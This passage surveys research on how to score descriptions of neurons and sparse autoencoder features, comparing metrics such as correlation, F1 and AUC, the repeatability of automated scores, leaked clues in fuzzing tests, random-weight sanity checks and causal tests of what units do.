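Oikarinen and colleagues scaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if the score falls by that much for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. They used simulated units that match a concept perfectly, and real units from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes and the output layer of GPT-2. The table gives the average results on real units for 12 of the 18 metrics.

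| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
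| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over every cutoff for counting the concept as present. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages.

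The "AUC" in the table compares how strongly the concept is present in inputs that activate the unit and inputs that don't. The AUC that CoSy reports for generated pictures compares the unit's activations on inputs with and without the concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC. Both scores fail, but AUC favors descriptions that are too general, while inverse AUC favors ones that are too specific.

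Scores that pass on average can do much worse in individual settings. For the output units of a network trained on scenes, F1 and IoU fell in only 56.8 percent of cases with missing labels, and AUPRC in 84.4 percent. The project page of Oikarinen and colleagues gives a stricter rule, at least 90 percent in each setting, which only correlation and cosine similarity meet. F1 and IoU probably do poorly here because of the cutoff for counting a unit as active. Suppose 100 photographs contain the concept, and the unit exceeds the cutoff on only four of them and on no other photographs. The IoU is then 4/100, or 0.04. If half the labels are removed and two of the four photographs are still labeled, the IoU is 2/52, which is still about 0.04. If three are still labeled, it rises to about 0.06.

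Correlation needs no such cutoff, and it is higher for the correct description of the dog-or-car unit. If activations are spread evenly over their ranges, and photographs with neither a dog nor a car have activations between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.75 for "dog" and 0.97 for "dog or car".

### Most failures come from rare activation

Recall and precision fail no matter how often the unit is active. Most other failures occur only when the unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on the 10 photographs out of 10,000 that contain a concept, and 0 on the rest. The scores after each change are as follows.

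| Metric | Correct labels | 5 labels missing | 10 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because most of it comes from the 9,990 photographs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. If the concept were in half the photographs, removing half its labels would lower accuracy to 0.75. Inverse AUC stays near 1 because the five activating photographs that lost their labels are far outnumbered by the 9,990 inactive ones. IoU ignores inputs where both lists are 0, so it drops by the same amount however rare the concept is. Consistent with this, more metrics passed on the bird dataset, where every concept appears in at least 5 percent of the images. The problem is worst for sparse autoencoder features, which are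 inactive on nearly all inputs.

Rarity also explains why sampling can make a good metric less reliable. OpenAI's simulation score uses correlation, but calculates it on a mixture of top and random passages. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. In the example above, the 25 random photographs have only about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of the 10 false labels. The score therefore usually stays the same, even though the description fits twice as many inputs as it should. In their simulation of equally rare units, the score fell only 2.7 percent of the time. This may be why Huang and colleagues (2023) found that some of OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions had fairly low F1 scores.

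Overly broad descriptions are also a problem in practice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared feature descriptions with exact text patterns that served as the correct answers. About half the descriptions matched almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 99.5 percent, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Units with known concepts

A metric could pass both tests and still be bad at choosing between real descriptions. In a second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concept is known, mostly output units, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description. They ranked all the pairs by score and calculated the ranking's AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair scores above every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing.

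Across ten settings, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81 each. Recall averaged only 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. Precision averaged 0.80 despite failing a label test, so failing metrics do not always score much lower than passing ones.

How well a metric does depends heavily on which wrong descriptions are included in the test. When the candidates for an ImageNet classifier were its 1,000 class names, recall and MAD both scored 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues then added broader categories, along with units built to represent them. Recall fell to 0.08 and MAD to 0.19, while correlation only fell from 1.00 to 0.94. A broad category such as "animal" has nearly perfect recall for every unit that responds to a particular animal, so recall cannot rank the correct name above it. Kopf and colleagues' check of CoSy with random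 class names resembles the easier test with only class names, in which nearly any metric does well.

Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to a unit's activations, a defect that neither label test reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units, the cosine similarity result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for every other metric stayed the same. The constant has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel it. They therefore recommend correlation, which subtracts the averages first.

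### What this means for generated inputs

A test with generated pictures takes its labels from the prompts. It labels every generated picture as containing the concept and every control photograph as lacking it. If the description is "dog" and the controls are the 10,000 photographs from the earlier example, the test labels 500 photographs of dogs as having no dog. The list c therefore already has missing labels.

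A metric that passes the missing-labels test would penalize a correct description for these gaps. CoSy's AUC and MAD do not, so they suit generated pictures, but for the same reason they barely penalize a description that is too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on such tests alone.

Generated inputs are still worth using. As Zaigrajew and colleagues note, natural datasets that isolate an arbitrary concept are hard to find, and a generator can produce examples for almost any description. Generated inputs also expose overly broad descriptions, which votes on top images miss. Pictures of "animals" would include bears and flamingos, which leave the pet unit inactive. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) likewise describes how, for language models, generating examples penalizes broad descriptions and matching known activating examples penalizes narrow ones.

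The two kinds of test can therefore be combined. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then calculating F1 from the two, as Huang and colleagues did. Another option is to have a model label every input, including the controls. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC. It passed both tests on simulated units, but for hidden units in ResNet-50 the score fell when labels were missing in 89 percent of cases, just short of the threshold.

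Some recent work reports more than one kind of score. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports both an AUC on generated images and a correlation on real images rated by SigLIP. But a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), still lists AUC and mean activation differences among the common measures.

### Are random label changes realistic?

Real descriptions go wrong in systematic ways. For example, calling a poodle unit "dog" adds labels to images of other dogs, which resemble poodles, rather than to random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on output units of an ImageNet classifier, using the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings. They replaced each class with its smallest superclass for the extra-labels test, and each superclass with its largest subclass for the missing-labels test.

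The paper calls the results essentially identical to those with random changes. The same metrics exceed 90 percent in both cases, but some of the failing ones improved considerably. With extra labels, AUC fell for 52 percent of units instead of 17 percent, and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating inputs, fell for 65 percent instead of none. A real superclass can contain far more than twice as many images as the original class, which may make the error easier to detect. Correlation fell for at least 99.6 percent of units in every version.

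The objection is stronger for units with several meanings. Random deletion removes labels from photographs that activate the unit strongly and weakly alike, whereas the label "dog" omits the cars, which activate the dog-or-car unit less than dogs do. If only the top 50 photographs count as active, "dog" has perfect recall, and even IoU scores it higher than "dog or car", as it did with the cutoff from *Network Dissection*. A metric that passes the missing-labels test can therefore still give an incomplete description the higher score if the cutoff is badly chosen.

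No metric can make up for inputs that are missing from the dataset. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the dataset never contains "Tom" in another context, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that if two features have the same description and are active on the same test inputs, their detection scores must be equal, whether measured by accuracy, AUC or F1. The paper found more than 100 features labeled "plural nouns". A high score for one of them does not show what distinguishes it from the others, although the label may be correct for all of them.

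### The cost of asking about every input

Recall remained popular partly because it is cheap to measure. Raters need to look only at the inputs that activate the unit, whereas correlation requires a label for every input. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three raters label every input would cost about $600 for a single unit and description.

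They reduce the number of labels needed by favoring images with a large product of the activation and SigLIP's rating of the concept, each measured relative to its average. To avoid the bias of top-and-random sampling, they give less weight to answers about images that were more likely to be chosen, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. This method reached similar accuracy with about one thirtieth of the labels.

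Raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 photographs in 10,000 contain a concept, one rater with that error rate would mislabel about 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. With a prior probability of 1 percent that the concept is present, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only about 6 percent, though a majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Three "yes" answers raise it to about 75 percent. Combining ratings this way reduced the number of ratings by roughly another factor of five, and the estimated cost of the whole study fell from $108,000 to $720.

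According to the study, it is the first crowdsourced evaluation of unit descriptions to use correlation. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", was the best method overall in the study's comparison on two image networks. Two of the researchers had invented that method, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Several scores in place of one

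A single correlation doesn't show whether a low-scoring description is too broad, too narrow or simply wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, report four scores for each description of a unit in a language model:

- *Clarity* compares activations on texts that a language model writes from the description with activations on ordinary sentences. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, using CoSy's kind of AUC.
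- *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on real sentences, which a language model has rated as clearly containing the concept or not. It leaves out partial matches.
- *Purity* uses the same rated sentences, but measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. It ranks the sentences by activation, takes the precision at each one that contains the concept, and averages.
- *Faithfulness* measures how far changing the unit's activation can make the model write about the concept. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word, and concerns the unit's effects.

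"Precision" in the purity score is the share of highly activating sentences that contain the concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues would call recall. For example, if the first and third of four ranked sentences contain the concept, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the purity is their average, 0.83. Applying the same formulas to photographs for the dog-or-car unit gives a clarity of about 0.93 for "dog" and 0.90 for "dog or car", so clarity again ranks the incomplete label higher. Purity ranks them correctly, at about 0.86 for "dog" and 1 for "dog or car".

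Low clarity with high purity suggests the opposite error, a description that is too broad. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because most texts written about belts did not activate the feature. Purity was high because the real sentences that did activate it contained the word.

Puri and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 randomly chosen units from one layer in each of several models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used existing descriptions generated by a model trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of units with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. A high simulation score was therefore poor evidence that a unit responded only to what its description named.

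Puri and colleagues also compared neurons in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. On average, the neurons had higher clarity than the features (0.67 versus 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 versus 0.69). The features seem to respond to fewer unrelated things, but they are harder to describe precisely enough to generate activating text. When the autoencoder had about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split concepts too finely for the describing model to put into words.

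Puri and colleagues call the four scores "necessary and sufficient" for judging a description, which is too strong. Clarity and responsiveness use a kind of AUC that barely changes when a rare concept loses half its labels, so detecting narrow descriptions depends mostly on purity. Both scores also take an absolute value, so a description can do well if its concept reliably gives the unit's lowest activations. This choice is deliberate, because some neurons encode a concept with negative values, but a reader then needs to know the direction to predict the activation.

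FADE is most useful for diagnosing what is wrong with a description, and later work such as *Circuit Insights* (2025) has adopted it. Correlation over a representative set of inputs is better supported as a way to rank descriptions by how well they predict activation.

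## Do automatic scores depend on the explanation or on how the test was built?

The reliability of a correlation between activations and judgments depends on the quality of the inputs and judgments. Changing the passages, the model that writes the description or the model that judges it could change a feature's score even though the feature stays the same. A program can also build the test in a way that makes a high score possible without the description.

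### The same feature on a new sample

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much the scores of sparse autoencoder features change when one part of the procedure changes. The study varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the description, and the description's wording. It used features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and covered four scores: simulation, which predicts activation token by token; detection, which sorts whole passages; fuzzing, which checks marked tokens; and the purity score from FADE. Gemini Flash did all the judging. It also wrote the descriptions, except where GPT-4o-mini replaced it to test the effect of the describing model.

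If a score measures a property of the feature, a feature that does well once should do well again. The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, expresses this as

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance from lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means each feature's score is the same every time it is repeated. An ICC near 0 means differences between features are no larger than repetition alone would produce.

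Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If a second draw gives them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the estimated ICC is about 0.96. If the second draw gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the average score is still 0.6, but the estimate falls to −1. An estimate from a sample can be negative even though the true ratio cannot. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. The table gives the ICCs for Pythia-160M.

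| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The effect of the random draw is the most worrying, because nobody intends it to affect the scores. For simulation on this model, the draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores. Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder architectures, but architecture accounted for less than 7 percent. Architecture's largest share for any score on either model was 11 percent, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50 percent.

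Detection was the steadiest score overall. On Apertus-8B, its ICC was 0.85 when the describing model changed and 0.93 when the wording changed. But its ICC across draws was only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, lower than fuzzing's both times. Fuzzing scores, however, changed a lot when a paraphrase replaced the original description, although the two should mean the same.

These low ICCs matter most for picking out individual features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on two draws overlapped about as much as random picks from the 250 features would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average. Averages over many features vary less between draws. If the draw shifts each feature's score at random by about 0.2, the average over 250 features shifts by only about 0.2/√250, or 0.013.

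The paper's warning against comparing architectures therefore applies mainly to numbers from different papers. A new text collection can shift all the scores together, and averaging doesn't remove the shift. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections. Testing two architectures in the same way avoids this problem, but the choice of score still matters. Two of the architectures differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

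The paper proposes repeating the test on several draws before interpreting the result. It treats an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap between top features of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. It also recommends reporting the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the describing model. Its experiments used a single judge and one layer per model, and it describes its variance shares as approximate.

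The study tests whether repeated measurements agree (reliability). It does not test whether they measure how well a description fits (validity), and repeated scores could agree perfectly even if they measured something else.

### Text from another source

Scores can differ between text collections because features are specialized. A feature that responds to legal language may be easy to describe on contracts and never activate on computer code. The choice of text also determines which features researchers can test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 258 of the sampled Pythia-160M features activated at least once on a collection called the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Specialization is less likely to account for differences between similar collections. Yet the Pile and C4, which the paper treats as general web text, also produced top-ten lists that overlapped no more than expected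 by chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated one BERT neuron were about song meanings in text from Quora but about dated events in text from Wikipedia. One cause of such changes was that the text collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from the activations alone. The sentences farthest along any given direction therefore differ in subject from one collection to the next.

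To explain why patterns appear at all, the researchers suggest that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in activation space, so the ten farthest along a direction often share a topic even if the direction does not represent that topic. Their control supports this. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 random directions (82 percent), compared with 80 percent for neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is special.

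A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all places. These sentences cannot fully explain the changing patterns, because the patterns still changed after the researchers removed them. Annotators also contributed some error, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

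Some directions have a meaning that carries over from one text collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four collections into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily with a probability of 2/120, or 1.7 percent. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most relations found in one collection therefore failed in at least one of the other three, and the researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

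### A rule that never reads the description

Even a large and varied sample can contain clues to the correct answers. Chen examined fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features. The main sample has 1,001 runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small.

The program usually built each activating example from 17 tokens centered on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. It then marked the most active tokens, which almost always include the ninth. For non-activating examples, it chose which tokens to mark with a random number generator, which it reset to the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every non-activating example, and almost never on the ninth token.

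Chen's rule, which predicts "yes" whenever the center token is marked, has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The stored language-model judges reached 0.838, even though they were given the descriptions.

The rule's exact score is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not keep the marks. Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in non-activating examples had instead been at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority.

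A second rule avoids this uncertainty by counting the marks and ignoring their positions. The program gave non-activating examples 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. Within a run, all non-activating examples have the same number of marks, so the rule accepts any example with a different number. It rejects every non-activating example, so its score of 0.969 means that it accepts about 94 percent of the activating ones.

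Chen also derives a limit on all such rules. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of some property of the marks, such as their number, in activating and non-activating examples. A rule that uses only this property satisfies

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no rule of this kind can do better than random guessing. If they don't overlap at all, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. A test builder can therefore remove the clue by drawing the marks for both kinds of example from the same distribution. Chen proposed this but did not build such a test.

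Rong and colleagues had found a similar leak in tests of local attributions, where the positions of removed pixels could reveal an image's class. Changing a test's layout can move such a clue without removing it. By default, the current version of Delphi no longer centers passages on the peak, but it marks one fixed position in every non-activating example. In items that Chen built with Delphi's code, only 4.3 percent of activating examples had a mark there. On these items, answering "yes" whenever that position was unmarked scored 0.978.

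OpenAI's simulation data has a different clue, because it lists each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages, and nowhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, but the result shows that a rule can score higher than GPT-4's predictions without distinguishing between tokens within a passage. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result is not evidence that it used this shortcut.

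The same caution applies to the fuzzing judges. In the main comparison they did worse than the center rule, which would be odd if they relied on it. For three judges, Chen looked at the few examples where the rule gives the wrong answer. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples with an unmarked center, and rejected all five non-activating examples with a marked center. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well, so they may still make some use of that clue. The rules do show that a score of 0.84 on these examples is not impressive by itself.

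### Removing the clue from the text

Chen tested whether a judge can do well without positional clues by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features had about ten windows, half around an activation and half chosen at random. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It predicted the feature's activation on every token, as in simulation.

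| Prediction on natural text windows | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real description | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the real description | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

A shuffled description is one that belongs to a different feature, so the large drop for both models is good evidence that they used the descriptions. Most of Jev's correlation also came from distinguishing tokens within a window (0.285) rather than distinguishing one window from another (0.045).

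Jev had scored 0.478 for the same 49 features on Neuronpedia's centered passages, and its score fell for 44 of them on the natural windows. The centering may have inflated the earlier scores, but the natural windows were also longer and had a different mix of examples. Features that scored well on one set generally scored well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore concludes that the clue is present but that harm to the ranking of features is "not shown".

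Training a judge on centered passages is riskier. A small model trained on them with descriptions reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, while the same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, which is 83 percent as high. On natural windows, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

The work is a preprint by a single author, and its main judge is a commercial product whose design and training data are not public. Other researchers can, however, run Llama themselves, which is why its results matter. Two open models of the same type as Jev did no better than their own shuffled controls.

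Chen proposes reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, on the same examples. Chen would count a score as evidence about the description only if it exceeds the rule's score and falls to that level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. Requiring a score to beat the rule seems too strict. If a judge scored 0.84 with real descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones, the descriptions would clearly matter, even if some rule reached 0.98 on the same examples. Shuffling tests more directly whether the descriptions matter, and a high score from the rule is a reason to rebuild the examples.

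The format of the question can also hide differences between descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tested this with 80 synthetic features, each with a true and a false description. The false description was right about which inputs activate the feature, but swapped those that activate it strongly with those that activate it moderately. Yes-or-no questions about whether an input activates the feature have the same correct answers under both descriptions, and the true one scored higher on such tests for at most 22 features. It scored higher for 67 when the task was to predict activation on a ten-step scale, and for all 80 in the paper's own test, in which a judge ranks three examples by activation. The false descriptions contained only ranking errors, which favored the paper's test, but the results show that a high detection or fuzzing score doesn't establish that a description is right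 about how strongly a feature responds.

### Features of a network with random weights

A judge can use a description properly and give it a high score even when the feature did not result from the network's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the weight-randomization check used on heat maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. One randomized version had the model's weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones. Some of these also kept the learned *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input.

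They also included a control that should produce no meaningful features. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the same word had a different embedding each time.

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found in 2023 that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the overlap does not appear in every model, and Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models.

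Random weights do not erase the structure of the input. Suppose an activation list is a sum of a few fixed directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the multipliers in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the multipliers stay the same, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that is active on one particular word. Networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps preserved this sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it. They leave open which of these effects explains the results for language models.

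They did find a difference that the fuzzing scores had not shown. For each feature, they calculated the share pᵢ of its activation that fell on each distinct token in its top examples, and then the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which would be expected if later features respond to more than individual tokens. In the randomized models, it tended to stay low.

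Commenters on an early version of the paper made much the same point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. One commenter argued that single-word features are the easiest kind to describe and score. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. The thread also quotes Anthropic on its 2023 experiment, in which a random one-layer model produced many single-word features and others that the researchers could make little sense of.

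These replies do not contradict Heap and colleagues, who say their result does not mean autoencoders fail to find learned features. The disagreement is mostly about how surprising the result is. A high average score cannot support the claim that an autoencoder has uncovered what the network learned, because a random network's features also score highly. Those high scores do not mean that fuzzing misjudges descriptions, since a random network's features can have correct descriptions, such as "the word span".

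### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

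- The *frozen decoder* kept random directions throughout training, while the encoder learned freely.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* could move each direction only a limited distance from its random start.
- The *frozen encoder* kept random weights, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For 200 features from each autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the top-activating passages, then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the restricted versions.) This comparison comes from a single training run.

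Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong for these scores. Each direction in the soft-frozen version had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. At that angle, its component perpendicular to the start is 0.6 of its length. Training can therefore shape a substantial part of each direction.

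A description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn sensible activation patterns, so freezing the encoder is the more relevant control. Scores were much lower with the encoder frozen, and only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The description scores can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones.

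Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern for reconstruction. With another autoencoder design, the ordinary version explained 85 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and the soft-frozen version explained 79 percent. The versions with a fully frozen decoder and a frozen encoder explained only 58 and 60 percent, respectively. The researchers describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that any new design should clearly beat their baselines.

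The baselines also show that the description scores don't test a feature's decoder direction, which determines what the feature adds to the model's activations when someone turns it up. The judge is given only passages and the feature's activations, so a feature could have an accurate description and a nearly perfect score even if its direction were mostly random.

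## Does a description that predicts activation also say what the unit does?

A description written from the inputs that activate a sparse autoencoder feature covers only what activates it, which can differ from what the feature changes in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give two examples from Google's language model Gemma 2. One feature, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". When they raised its activation far above normal, the model repeated "school" rather than "primary", as if continuing from the word "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, makes the model write about hair. When they raised its activation moderately, the model continued "She saw" with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". But none of the words that activate this feature most were forms of "hair".

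To see how common such cases are, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token. This calculation, the *logit lens*, lists the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most activating tokens that are on the list. Its *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the highest-ranked listed token after a neutral prompt. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

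A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. The "primary" feature scored almost zero because its list contains forms of "primary", while its effect was to produce "school". The list leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it is a poor guide to the effects of early features.

### Three ways to change an activation

Researchers measure a unit's effect by replacing its activation u(x) with a value z and recomputing the output. In the earlier notation, the output f(x) = g(u(x), r(x)) becomes g(z, r(x)).

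| Intervention | Value of z | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero or an average | The output depended on the unit's activation |
| Steering | u(x) + α | Extra activation has an effect |
| Swapping | u(x′), from another input | The activation carries something that differs between x and x′ |

A change in the output is hard to interpret without controls. A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction disrupts a language model's text, so researchers also change randomly chosen units by a comparable amount. Sparse autoencoder features also need a different baseline, because the autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. Suppose the model scores "wonderful" 2.0 points higher than "awful". Replacing its activations with the autoencoder's approximation lowers this gap to 1.7, and ablating one feature as well lowers it to 1.5. The feature's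 effect is 0.2, but a comparison with the original model would give 0.5 because it would include the 0.3 drop caused by the approximation.

Random units are not always a sufficient control. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons, mostly by how much ablating them mattered. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions also made almost no difference. These activations barely changed between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needed this nearly constant signal,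 but nothing suggested that the neurons stored facts about particular capitals.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both causes and effects in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They examined the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's project, starting with 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

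To test what causes a neuron to activate, the researchers had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether those strings fit the description. On average, 64 percent of the strings that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50 percent of the strings that activated it fit the description (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim covered only the strongest activations.

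To test the neurons' effects, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tested four concepts (numbers, verbs, times and places) with tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. Within a layer or group of layers, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1 percent, 6 percent, and so on up to all of them. The score was the share of swaps that changed the output as expected.

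Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. They did better than random only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons chosen by a simple correlation between their activations and the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect. No single neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way on any task.

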